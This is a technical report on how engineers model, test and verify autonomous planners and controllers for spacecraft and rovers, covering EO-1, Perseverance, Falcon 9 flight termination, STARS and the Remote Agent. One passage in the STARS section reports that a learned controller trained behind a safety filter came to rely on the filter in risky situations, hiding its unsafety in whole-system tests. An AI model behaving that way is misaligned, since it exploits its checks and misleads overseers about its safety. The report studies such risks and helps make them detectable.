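Adding a constraint can block useful or even protective activities, but it cannot permit a plan that the old model excluded. Deleting one can, so a reviewer of a deletion should check whether any newly permitted plan could harm the spacecraft.

The constraint on the transceiver's changes of state had excluded only switching on a transceiver that was already on and switching off one that was already off. Deleting it is safe if repeating these commands does no harm. The team's judgement that the deletion posed no risk seems reasonable, although the accounts do not mention any tests of repeated commands.

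The voltage rule is harder to judge because it may have had a useful purpose. An engineer presumably wanted to prevent the satellite from transmitting with a faulty power supply. The rule was impossible to satisfy before power-on, but SCL could have switched the transceiver on, waited for valid readings and checked them before it started the downlink:

power on → wait for readings → check levels → transmit.

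This would have kept the protection and removed the contradiction. Neither account mentions this option or explains whether another check already covered the hazard.

A reviewer should first find out why the constraint exists, starting with the list from the hazard review. If the constraint is a safeguard against a listed hazard, the team needs to confirm that the remaining safeguards are sufficient. The reviewer should also check whether JPL's generator copies the constraint from CASPER to SCL. If it does, deleting one line from the CASPER model removes the check from both layers the next time someone runs the generator.

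Tests that focus on the changed activity are not enough either. They will confirm that the blocked downlink now works, but they may miss an unusual, dangerous plan that the old constraint happened to prevent. The team could run the old and new models on the same large set of requests and examine every plan that only the new model permits. It should also run the independent safety monitor and keep any monitor rule that matches the deleted constraint until the review is complete.

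The 2009 change to EO-1's imaging is a better example of how to relax a model. In 2004 and 2005 the engineers removed the constraints that had caused trouble, but in 2009 they used a better model of Hyperion's temperature to replace a crude restriction with one closer to the real limit. NASA credits the improved thermal model with a 33 per cent increase in the imaging rate.

### The record after 2005

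NASA's summary of the years to 2017 includes totals for images and commands but no count of modelling errors, false alarms or operator interventions. No public tally comparable to JPL's seems to cover the years after July 2005, so it is unclear whether anomalies became rarer as the team corrected the models.

The satellite survived until it ran out of fuel. This period is much better evidence against dangerous omissions than the first 2,700 images. An omission that led to a dangerous plan once in 10,000 images would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of never doing so in the 67,000 images that EO-1 took under ASE.

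This calculation assumes that the model and the kinds of request stayed the same, but both changed. The 2009 change, for example, introduced longer series of images, and the tens of thousands of images taken before it provide little evidence about those series. A dangerous plan might also have occurred without causing lasting damage, because fault protection stopped it or the sun happened to be in another part of the sky.

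## Onboard planning on later missions

While EO-1 was still in service, JPL put CASPER on a second satellite, the much smaller IPEX (Intelligent Payload Experiment). *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists 14 months of operation in 2013 and 2014. IPEX tested fast onboard image processing for a proposed Earth-observation mission.

Chien reports that the IPEX team followed the same software process as the ASE team, including safety reviews and tests with ordinary, unusual and extreme values. But IPEX had no active attitude control and could not turn towards a target, so its model needed no constraints like those on EO-1's wheels and turns. The team also replaced SCL with an executive based on the Linux command shell.

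IPEX ran Linux both in flight and on the ground, so tests on ordinary computers could reveal faults that tests on EO-1's workstations would have missed. However, using the same operating system does not help testers find a wrong limit in the model.

### What Perseverance's planner schedules

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 and at first worked from a master sequence, a timed list that fixed when the rover woke, warmed its motors, carried out each activity and went back to sleep. Operators could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time and energy. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, cite a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities used, on average, 28 per cent less than their allotment.

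JPL began work in 2016 on an onboard planner that could use this surplus. Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, so it can save energy by going to sleep if it finishes early. The planner schedules the rover's activities, sleep and heating, but not its radio contacts. Operators still decide what each activity does and prepare its command sequence, which the planner then starts.

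Operators send the rover a plan file with up to 100 activities, each with a priority and constraints:

| Type of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Time window | A drive may start only between certain times |
| Resource limit | The battery must stay above 40 per cent |
| Exclusive use | Two activities cannot use the same device at once |
| Dependency | Images of the new location come after the drive |
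| Heating | Motors must be warm before and during use |

On EO-1, the model stayed on the satellite and operators sent it new goals. On Perseverance, part of the model arrives with every plan file, which covers about two Martian days, or sols, on average, so the operations staff are continually writing and checking new constraints. More permanent information, such as heating tables and the maximum power draw, is stored separately.

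### How the planner applies the constraints

CASPER starts with a faulty plan and repairs it. Perseverance's planner adds one activity at a time, in order of priority, and only at a time that satisfies every constraint. It begins with the activity's time window and removes the start times that each constraint rules out. Here is an invented example for a 30-minute set of images:

| Constraint | Start times that remain |
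|---|---|
| Time window | 10:00–14:00 |
| Another activity uses the camera until 10:45 | 10:45–14:00 |
| No images during a radio contact from 11:30 to 11:45 | 10:45–11:00 and 11:45–14:00 |
| The drive must finish first, at about 12:20 | 12:20–14:00 |
| The battery must stay above its minimum | 12:20–13:15 |

The planner chooses a time between 12:20 and 13:15 and goes on to the next activity. It never moves an activity it has already placed, so it may leave out a low-priority activity that a more thorough search could have fitted in. This loses some science but keeps the calculation short. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that generating a schedule takes six seconds on average, on a 133 MHz processor shared by about 90 programs.

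A second program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. About once a second, it checks whether it can start the next activity early or has to delay it. If the drive ends at 12:05, for example, the controller can start the imaging early without waiting for a new schedule. The planner makes new schedules less often: when a plan starts, when the rover wakes, about once an hour while it is awake, and after a significant change, such as a failed activity.

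Dependencies need careful wording. Suppose activity D depends on activity C, and the operators can choose among three conditions:

| D's condition | C succeeds | C runs but fails | C never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has succeeded | D runs | D does not run | D does not run |
| C has finished | D runs | D runs | D does not run |
| C has finished or is not scheduled | D runs | D runs | D runs |

The third condition keeps the activities in order without letting one failure cancel the rest of the day. But this condition would be wrong for an activity that is safe only if C has worked. All three conditions are valid and give the same result on a normal day, so a reviewer has to know what D needs from C.

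Parjan and Gaines describe another rule that a reviewer could easily misread. If a condition names an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two plans, the software treats the condition as false. Even "X is not scheduled" is false if X is in none of those plans. A mistyped name can therefore block an activity but cannot accidentally satisfy a condition.

### Protection outside the planner

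ASE ran on a separate processor from EO-1's main flight software, but Perseverance's planner is part of the rover's flight software. In 2022 Chien gave the planner's size as about 56,000 lines of code. Gaines counts 45,000 lines in the version in flight, excluding comments, and says a program generated 12,000 of them. The totals may differ because of how the lines were counted as well as changes to the software. By Gaines's count, the planner makes up 5 per cent of the rover's flight software.

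JPL limits the harm from planner errors by sending the planner's requests through the same programs that handle commands from the ground. These programs check, for example, that a sleep period will not interrupt a radio contact. Fault monitors check power, battery charge and temperatures independently of the schedule, and JPL added new monitors for the battery and for errors in plans. JPL also limited the planner's priority and how often it can run, to keep it from holding up other programs.

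The developers also chose simpler methods where these made the planner easier to verify. They replaced the search for a heating time with a table lookup, which guaranteed that this step would end. They then proved that the whole scheduling process always ends. A more adaptive way of timing new schedules would have used the rover's time slightly better, but they judged that the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

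### Testing and review

Reich and Chien considered scenario tests like EO-1's insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complex and its activities and surroundings are less predictable. JPL therefore focused on functional tests, each targeting one capability, such as heating or dependencies. Testers and flight software engineers reviewed the proposed tests to see whether they covered the requirements, and the lead testers reviewed the results afterward. Parjan and Gaines counted 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests for the first release. Reich and Chien later counted 182 test cases in 35 groups.

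The testers could also use plans from about 500 sols, or 17 months, of operations on Mars. They converted these into plan files for the new planner and used the rover's records to set realistic temperatures, durations and battery levels. Because they had this material, they dropped a set of random tests they had planned.

Real plans are a good source of ordinary cases, but operators had written these plans with wide margins and a fixed order of activities. Like EO-1's past sequences, they probably contained few cases near the rover's limits. The functional tests covered some of these cases, since engineers could enter unusual temperatures or make an activity fail.

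Before the first release, testing uncovered 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating control. The team fixed some in the code and worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule for operators. A flight rule avoids the risk of new code, but staff or ground software must apply it to every plan.

### From first tests to routine use

Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes a gradual introduction:

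| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Trials on a nearly identical rover on Earth |
| April–September 2023 | Tabletop exercises in writing plans with constraints |
| May–July 2023 | Three tests on Mars, from 30 minutes with dummy activities to a full sol of real work |
| August 2023 | Two-week rehearsal with normal staff and procedures |
| 5 October 2023 | Routine use, with the order of activities fixed |
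| Later release | Reordering of activities, and optional activities |

Unlike EO-1's tabletop review, the exercises were mainly practice for the staff who would write the constraints. Over 150 people also took a training course lasting more than ten hours. For about the first six months, a planner specialist joined each shift to check the new plan files and the results from Mars.

JPL never switched on some of the planner's features, such as choosing activities to make the best use of data storage, because their benefit did not justify the testing and training they required. Some needs also did not fit the planner's general rules. For example, switching a heater in the sample-handling arm puts a mechanical load on the arm and can disturb its force measurements. Operators therefore have to keep the rover awake through several activities, although the planner would normally let it sleep between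 them.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. The plans included 11,864 activities that staff had requested, 17.4 km of driving and eight rock samples. Chien (2026), which has the same title, reports over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025. JPL went back to the master sequence only for a software update and for solar conjunction, when the sun interferes with radio contact.

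The planner can also add optional activities if enough time and energy remain. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of the optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities. This suggests that much of the operators' old margin was unnecessary.

### Anomalies on Perseverance

By March 2025 the Perseverance mission had filed 25 anomaly reports related to the new way of working, out of 159 in total. EO-1 had a similar number in its first 22 months, but the counts are not comparable because most of Perseverance's reports concern problems that staff caught on the ground. None of the reports led JPL to stop using the planner.

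Six reports involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of them to heating, one and a half to the planner's software and one to a ground tool, apparently splitting one report between two causes. In one case, the planner failed to schedule an activity. In another, operators activated a plan by an unusual radio route, exposing a software flaw, and the rover rejected the plan. The mission lost some activities in both cases, but the rover was not in danger.

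The ground model also had errors. It was wrong about which activities could run at the same time, and it predicted a lower battery charge than the rover had. Because of the second error, operators planned less work than the battery could support, and the rover had to discard energy once the battery was full. Soon after the planner entered service, about 20 per cent of the energy it saved was wasted because of limits on the battery's charge.

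### Tools that explain a schedule

Perseverance's operators also have a scheduler on the ground. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that by March 2021 this scheduler supported daily operations and included Crosscheck, a tool that explains the schedules. Crosscheck helps users find out which constraints kept an activity out of the schedule. In the example of the 30-minute images, if the battery constraint had ruled out every start time after 12:00, no start time would have remained, and the user could have seen that the battery and the drive were the cause.

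Crosscheck is therefore most useful for errors of excess. If the model omits a constraint, an operator can often work out which one from a badly timed activity, but only after noticing that the time is wrong.

JPL has a program that reruns the planner's code for schedules made on Mars, starting from the conditions recorded on the rover. Engineers can then follow every step, including choices the rover did not have room to report.

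### Other onboard planners

JPL has a third planner, MEXEC, which it tested on the small space telescope ASTERIA from 4 to 20 September 2019. MEXEC and Perseverance's planner use the same code to predict states and resources. In February 2025, Reich and Chien listed two moon missions as scheduled for that year: CADRE, a group of rovers with MEXEC, and MoonRanger, a single autonomous rover. In JPL's FAME demonstration, spacecraft coordinate their observations. Chien dates its first flights to fall 2024 and says it is planned to last three years and involve up to 50 spacecraft and other assets.

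Such missions are still unusual. *AI for Science (Space)* (Chien, 2025) lists many uses of automated scheduling, including for the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, but estimates that the missions using it are a tiny fraction of those that could benefit. Many of these schedulers run on the ground, where staff can check a plan before sending it.

### Autonomous flight termination

A flight termination system destroys a rocket that has become a danger to people on the ground. Safety officers traditionally watched the flight and sent the destruct command, but a rocket can become dangerous faster than a person can react. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, describes the automatic system on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

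NASA, the U.S. Air Force and the research agency DARPA developed the core software, and SpaceX added a layer to connect it to the rocket. Engineers supply the rules for each mission as configuration, so they can change them without rewriting the core program, as with CASPER and its model. A rule might end the flight if the rocket's predicted point of impact leaves a permitted area. The types of rule come from the practice of human safety officers, so specialists already know them.

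The system has a much simpler task than a planner. It only decides whether to end the flight, while a planner has to search for a series of activities. It is completely independent of the rocket's own software, so an error in that software should not affect it. It has two redundant units, either of which can end the flight. This protects against the failure of one unit, but not against a wrong rule if both units use the same configuration.

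The system first flew on 13 Falcon 9 launches in shadow mode, in which it made decisions but could not act on them. It became the primary system on 19 February 2017. Its requirement was 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate this by trials alone, engineers would need n successes in a row such that

0.999^n ≤ 0.05,

or about 3,000 trials. Thirteen successes support a reliability of only about 79 per cent at the same confidence. Shadow flights are also better at revealing false alarms than missed dangers, because most rockets stay on course. Most of the evidence for the system's reliability must therefore come from analysis and ground tests.

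### Learned control behind explicit limits

A planner like CASPER builds its plans from a list of constraints that a reviewer can read. A neural network that learns by trial and error from rewards in a simulation has no such list. Its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers that have no obvious meaning on their own.

The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme places a separate safety filter between a learned controller and the satellite. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes satellites that inspect or dock with another spacecraft. The filter enforces 14 constraints at once, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. Some of these constraints resemble EO-1's, such as keeping sensitive sensors pointed away from the sun.

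The team writes each constraint as a function h of the satellite's state x, with the requirement

h(x) ≥ 0.

For example, if two satellites must stay at least 50 metres apart, h is the distance between them minus 50. At 60 metres h is 10, and at 40 metres it is −10, which violates the constraint.

The programme uses two kinds of filter. Suppose the speed limit near another satellite is 0.5 metres per second and the learned controller requests a thrust that would take the satellite to 0.6. A switching filter rejects the request and hands control to a simpler backup controller. An optimising filter changes the request as little as the constraints allow, so it might reduce the thrust so that the satellite reaches 0.5. The team used switching for constraints that did not suit optimisation, such as a limit on total fuel.

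The constraints came from a hazard analysis, much like the safeguards on EO-1. Their intent stayed largely the same during the programme, but their exact mathematical meaning changed with the type of filter and the task. Reviewers therefore need to check the formula as well as the sentence it came from. In the prototype interface, the operator can change a limit, rank the constraints by priority or switch one off. This is useful when a mission changes, but an operator in a hurry could remove a protection that the hazard analysis required.

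The filter also affects what the controller learns. When the team trained the controller with the filter but didn't penalise it for relying on the filter, the controller came to depend on the filter in risky situations. Such a controller may behave badly without the filter, so testing the whole system can hide how unsafe the controller is.

Researchers at Stanford worked with the team to prove directly that a simple two-dimensional docking controller, starting anywhere in a certain region, would eventually dock and would never do so too fast. Hobbs and colleagues note that such proofs are so far limited to systems with few kinds of observation and action and fairly simple motion. STARS has run in simulation and in laboratories, including tests on spacecraft processors, but not in orbit. The team left a detailed evaluation of the operator's interface to later work.

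### Drives planned with a generative model

In December 2025 JPL used a generative AI model to plan two of Perseverance's drives. The first, on 8 December, covered 210 metres (Mars Daily, *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*), and the second took place on 10 December (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*). The model used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints for the rover to follow.

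This planning took place on Earth, so engineers could check the result before sending it. They ran the commands in a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than half a million telemetry values to confirm that the commands were safe and compatible with the flight software. *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, adds that the model was Anthropic's Claude, that engineers made minor edits to its route and that the rover had to stay within defined zones. These details are second-hand, but they suggest that the explicit limits applied to where the rover could drive, not to how the model chose a route.

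A simulation can show how the rover will respond to its commands, but it may not include rocks too small to see from orbit. The rover's own navigation software still has to avoid such obstacles. JPL's animation shows the software comparing possible paths during the drive.

The checks on these drives resembled those on a traditional command sequence. Engineers had no model of constraints that explained why every route would be acceptable, so they reviewed each finished route. Such review is practical for two drives with hours to prepare, but it would not work for a generative model that replanned onboard between radio contacts, because only software could then check each new route before the rover followed it.

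## Declarative models compared with procedural code

Where engineers cannot review each finished plan, the argument for using a declarative model instead of more procedural code combines four claims:

- Constraints are easier to review when they are all in one place.
- An engine that several missions use builds up a history of tests.
- A rule that an engineer states once applies to every plan.
- A program can generate further checks from the model.

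All four are plausible, but each depends on conditions that EO-1 only partly met. Well-organised procedural code can also have some of the same benefits.

### One rule, written once or many times

In a planning model, EO-1's rule against turning, or slewing, with open instrument covers takes one statement:

turn requires covers = closed.

In procedural code, the same protection is spread over many scripts, as in these invented examples:

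| Script | Protection for the instruments |
|---|---|
| Image of a target | Closes the covers, then turns |
| Return after an image | Closes the covers, then turns |
| Calibration on the moon | Closes the covers, then turns |
| Recovery after an interrupted image | None, because the programmer assumed the covers would be closed |

The recovery script works if the interruption comes before the covers open, but if it comes while the satellite is taking an image, the satellite turns with its cameras exposed. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because a tester would have to interrupt the imaging at the right moment.

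Suppose 20 scripts contain a turn, and the programmer has a 1 per cent chance of forgetting the covers in each. The chance that at least one script is wrong is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

An engineer who writes the rule once, with the same chance of forgetting it, leaves it out only 1 per cent of the time, but that omission leaves all 20 kinds of turn unprotected. The average number of unprotected kinds is therefore 0.2 with either method.

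The team has more chances to notice the mistake in the model than in the script, because any test that includes a turn might expose the missing constraint. The error in the script shows up only when an image is interrupted. This advantage is smaller for a limit that plans rarely approach, such as Hyperion's 19 minutes.

A single statement is also easier to change. If engineers found that the covers needed ten seconds to lock, they would edit one constraint in the model. In the procedural version, they would have to find and edit all 20 scripts.

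Scripts that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. Suppose one script checks that the covers are closed and starts a five-minute turn. Two minutes later, a calibration script opens the covers. Each script is correct by itself, but together they break the rule. A planner has to schedule the two activities at different times, because the constraint applies for the whole turn.

A careful programmer can avoid many of these problems without a planner. All 20 scripts could call one shared procedure that closes the covers, turns the satellite and keeps the covers closed until the turn ends. The programmer could also add a check that rejects dangerous commands before they run, much as EO-1's fault protection does. Comparing the model with scattered scripts therefore makes it look better than comparing it with well-organised code would.

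However, a check in front of the command path can only reject a command or correct the satellite's state at the last moment. A planner can find the problem hours earlier and rearrange the other activities. This matters most for resources such as recorder space, where the command that causes the shortage may look harmless when the satellite receives it.

### Reviewing a model and reviewing a script

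EO-1's constraints were spread across several places. CASPER and SCL had separate models, the flight software contained fault protection written in C, and a ground script checked file numbers. A reviewer who read only the CASPER model would have seen most of the planning constraints but not all of the satellite's protections.

A script also shows reviewers what will happen and in what order, whereas reviewers of a model have to work out which plans it permits. For a fixed procedure, such as starting a camera, the script may well be clearer.

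The developers of ASE used declarative models for some purposes and procedural scripts for others. Chien and colleagues note that SCL easily expresses procedures such as "do A, then do B, then wait for condition C". They found that combining such procedures with CASPER's activities, states and resources was "invaluable" for covering a wide range of situations. Their experience supports moving many constraints into a model while keeping short, fixed procedures as scripts.

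### What a reused engine inherits

When several missions use the same planning engine, each can find errors that the others missed, and later missions benefit from the corrections. A mission that writes its own scripts starts with code that has been used and corrected less. But past tests are good evidence only for the features that a new mission uses in the same way.

CASPER was a mature program by the time of ASE, yet JPL had to patch its scheduling algorithm twice in 2005. EO-1 also carried a reduced version of the engine, so not all the evidence from earlier uses of the full version applied to it.

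The Remote Agent had a similar problem with its programming language. Its developers used a widely used commercial version of Lisp. Nayak and colleagues report that most of the late integration problems with Lisp arose when the team moved it to VxWorks, the spacecraft's operating system. Some functions that Lisp needed were missing, and others did not work as expected. The team also had to change how Lisp switched between threads, because the original method conflicted with the design of Deep Space One's flight software.

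### Model checking the Remote Agent's executive

The Remote Agent combined a planner that used a declarative model with an executive written as a conventional multithreaded program. Its faults therefore show which risks remain when only the planning constraints are declarative.

The executive ran several tasks at once, and each could depend on certain properties of the spacecraft, such as a camera being on. A task locked such a property in a table to prevent other tasks from changing it, for example by switching the camera off. A background program, called a daemon, compared this table with a database of the spacecraft's current state. If a locked property no longer held, the daemon interrupted the tasks that depended on it. When nothing had changed, the daemon waited for an event.

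Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked this part of the executive with Spin in April and May 1997. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and properties, and checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails, every task that relies on it stops.

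Analysis with Spin uncovered five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which occur only when threads run in certain orders. One of these violated the requirement to release locks, and the other three violated the requirement to stop tasks. The fifth error only made some code run twice.

In one of them, the daemon could miss an event:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that the table and database agree | No change |
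| 2 | Checks a counter and finds no new events | No change |
| 3 | Has decided to sleep but is still awake | A property fails, and the counter goes up |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | The failure remains unnoticed |

The event in step 3 would have woken a sleeping daemon, but the daemon was not yet asleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

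Each search took at most about 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states. Building the model took 12 work-weeks over six calendar weeks. The executive's programmers thought that they would probably not have found the errors without the analysis, and that it had also revealed a major design flaw.

### The deadlock of May 1999

The same mistake stopped the Remote Agent in flight. One thread of the executive checked its event counter, which showed no new events. The event it needed arrived after that check but before the thread went to sleep, so the thread missed it. The second thread could not send another event until it received a signal from the first. Each thread then waited for the other, a condition called deadlock.

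Havelund and colleagues explain that programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 analysis had ended. That analysis was meant to evaluate model checking, so nobody had the task or the resources to extend it to the whole executive. More than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed had also failed to trigger the deadlock, because it required an unlikely sequence of events.

After the failure, the researchers tested how quickly they could find the fault themselves. They received the executive's code on a Friday, knowing only that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive. One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, without telling the second group where it suspected the fault. The second group wrote a simplified version in Java, which the program Java PathFinder translated for Spin. By Sunday morning, Spin had reported the deadlock.

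This was fast, but members of both groups had noticed that the fault resembled the 1997 error. An unfamiliar fault might have taken them much longer to find.

The fault was in the executive's code, so even a perfect planning model could not have prevented it. A spacecraft with its operating constraints in a model still depends on the programs that carry out its plans.

The deadlock also shows the danger of writing the same logic more than once. Programmers had repeated the pattern of checking a counter and then going to sleep, and correcting it in one part of the executive did not correct it in another. A single shared procedure in ordinary Lisp could have avoided this, so the case is better evidence for stating a rule once than for stating it declaratively.

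The team's response gives some support to the claim that plans are easier to change than code. According to Nayak and colleagues, the team designed, programmed and tested the new six-hour scenario overnight in about ten hours. Deep Space One's managers accepted the scenario but refused a patch for the deadlock because it had not been tested enough. They considered a second deadlock very unlikely within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it happened.

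In the second run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's startup. This was not an error in the planner's model either. But two short runs are too little evidence to estimate how often models and code fail.

### Defect rates and the size of the code

The Space Shuttle's defect rate is the lowest of several that Chien cites for software after testing and release. Applied to 100,000 lines, about the size of ASE's code, these rates give very different totals:

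| Software | Defects per thousand lines | Defects in 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 | 10 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | 20 |
| A broad reliability survey | 1.4 | 140 |
| A survey of military systems | 5–55 | 500–5,500 |

These figures are not estimates for ASE. The surveys covered different software and may have counted defects differently. Bug counts can vary widely even for a single system, such as the Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues report over 800 bugs in six months of tests on its simpler testbeds, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 in 18 months. The two accounts may cover different components or include different kinds of bug.

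ASE ran alongside EO-1's flight software and did not replace it, so it probably increased the total number of programming faults on the satellite, whatever its own fault rate. Any gain in safety therefore had to come from better plans and additional checks.

The same rates are even less useful for the planning model. EO-1's model had about 7,300 lines, so the rates would give anything from fewer than one defect to about 400. They also treat a constraint like a line of code, though a wrong limit can affect every plan, while a faulty line in a program may run only in rare circumstances. On the other hand, one constraint can replace checks in 20 scripts, which leaves fewer places to make a mistake, and a rate per line would miss this benefit. Violations per thousand plans would be a fairer measure if the plans covered the same work.

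Chien considers most of ASE's anomalies to be systems engineering issues that appeared in software, rather than basic programming errors such as faulty memory allocation. For example, one rule required valid voltage readings from a radio before it was switched on. A programmer could have written the same impossible condition into a script. A declarative model may make such a misunderstanding easier to find, but it does not give engineers the knowledge they lack.

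The picture is less clear in JPL's own classification, because software faults slightly outnumber modelling errors among the anomalies JPL describes in detail. But some anomalies not classed as modelling errors, such as the recorder's shutdown in November 2003, also came from unexpected interactions between programs.

### Plans that nobody has tested

A ground team can test the exact commands of a fixed sequence, but not the commands an onboard planner will create in flight. Nayak and colleagues write that people considered the Remote Agent risky partly because it could create "new untested sequences."

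A small difference in the list of asteroids made the planner's search follow a different path in flight than in ground tests. This worried the team until the planner produced a correct plan. With a fixed sequence, the commands tested on the ground would have stayed the same even if the target file had changed.

A planner can also fail to produce a plan in time. From January 1999, the team submitted 22 change requests for the Remote Agent's planner. In the vast majority of these cases, the planner was working correctly but could not finish its search within the time limit. A fixed sequence avoids this failure because people have done the planning beforehand. A mission with an onboard planner needs a safe state in which the spacecraft can wait without a plan.

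However, testing the exact commands does not guarantee that they will work. The test assumes a predicted spacecraft state and often runs on a testbed that lacks some of the real equipment, as EO-1's did. If the spacecraft's actual state differs from the prediction, a timed sequence can do little to adapt.

The better method depends partly on how often the work changes. Orbit burns are rare, use fuel that the satellite cannot replace, and allow specialists time to check the commands. EO-1's team kept these burns under ground control even when CASPER planned the other activities. The satellite took about 100 images a week, however, and their targets changed. A ground team would have had to write new command sequences for these images, although people could have checked the commands before the satellite carried them out.

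Engineers can also make a planner's output more predictable. Early on, EO-1 routinely returned to a neutral position, which left fewer unfamiliar combinations to test but meant it took fewer images.

### Code generated from statecharts

Engineers can get some of the benefits of a model without a planner by drawing a statechart, a diagram that shows the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. An arrow between states can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the change can happen. For the instrument covers, an engineer could draw an arrow from "closed" to "open" with the guard "satellite is still". Another arrow, for starting a turn, could have the guard "covers are closed".

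JPL's Autocoder turns statecharts into C or C++ code, and can also generate a simulator and a Spin model from the same diagram. Engineers therefore don't have to build the Spin model by hand, as they had to for the Remote Agent's executive. A wrong condition in the diagram will appear in everything the Autocoder generates, as with the checks that JPL generated for SCL.

In *Automatic Code Generation for Instrument Flight Software*, Wagstaff, Benowitz and colleagues used the Autocoder to generate code for part of a radio protocol that Mars orbiters and rovers use to communicate. They drew one statechart for making contact, with 11 states and 20 transitions, and another for changing the radio settings, with 12 states and 17 transitions. The generated code passed the relevant flight software tests for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, although the mission did not use it in its software update.

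The diagrams also exposed gaps in the protocol's written standard, which defined no way to enter one state and no way to exit a loop. Engineers could resolve these gaps before they generated the code.

The original software had many separate blocks of code that chose an action based on the radio's current state. Wagstaff and colleagues report that much of the development effort went into making sure each block included the right states. With the statechart, a one-line call could often replace a block of one or two dozen lines.

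The team could also apply a change to several states at once. The standard allowed a calling radio to respond to a valid reply in only one state, but tests showed that allowing this in three states would be more robust. The engineers enclosed those three states in a larger state and gave it a single arrow for the reply. This is similar to stating a constraint once for many activities.

JPL had used generated code on earlier missions too. Deep Space One, which carried the Remote Agent, also had fault protection code that engineers generated from statecharts with a commercial tool. Chien reports that engineers generated significant amounts of code for the Curiosity rover from statecharts and similar specifications.

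No Magic (2015), the maker of the drawing tool MagicDraw, says that Curiosity used statechart code for automatic manoeuvres, launch, cruise, landing and rover modes. It also lists benefits, such as documentation that always matches the code. The company had an interest in promoting its tool, but it acknowledges that diagrams take time to draw and may be excessive for a simple list of steps.

The three approaches divide the work differently:

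| Question | Scripts | Statechart code | Declarative model with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works out the order of actions? | Programmer | Engineer who draws the diagram | Planner |
| Where are the conditions? | In each script or a shared procedure | On the diagram's states and arrows | In the model |
| What can the team test before flight? | The exact steps | Each transition and many sequences of events | A sample of possible plans |
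| Can it rearrange a week of activities? | Only if someone programs this | Only if someone programs this | Yes |

A statechart suits equipment that must respond to events in a known way, such as a radio that has lost contact. It is less suited to choosing among 100 images when there isn't enough power or recorder space for all of them, because an engineer would have to specify the response to each situation. A spacecraft can use both methods, so that a planner chooses the activities and generated code carries them out.

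### No controlled comparison of error rates

Chien, Nayak et al., and Havelund et al. report no controlled comparison of error rates between declarative models and procedural code, in space or elsewhere. The claim that declarative models are safer therefore depends mainly on engineering arguments and the history of individual missions.

Wagstaff and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, but they compare code length rather than error counts. Their generated code for making contact had 367 lines, and generated code tended to be longer than the original. The comparison was inexact because the original code also handled functions that the statechart left out. Much of the extra code recorded state changes automatically, so the added length was not necessarily a disadvantage.

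EO-1's record before and after ASE cannot settle the question either, because over the same period the staff gained experience and the mission took more images and automated some of its ground work. The comparison would also need a count of command errors from the years of manual planning to set against JPL's count of about 25 anomalies.

A fair experiment would give several teams the same documents and simulated spacecraft. Some would write a planning model, and the others would write well-organised procedural code with shared safety checks. Each method would need several teams, because differences in skill could otherwise hide the effect of the method. An independent safety monitor would then count violations in the same scenarios. The experimenters would also change a few operating limits after the first version is complete, because a declarative model should have its greatest advantage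 when limits change.
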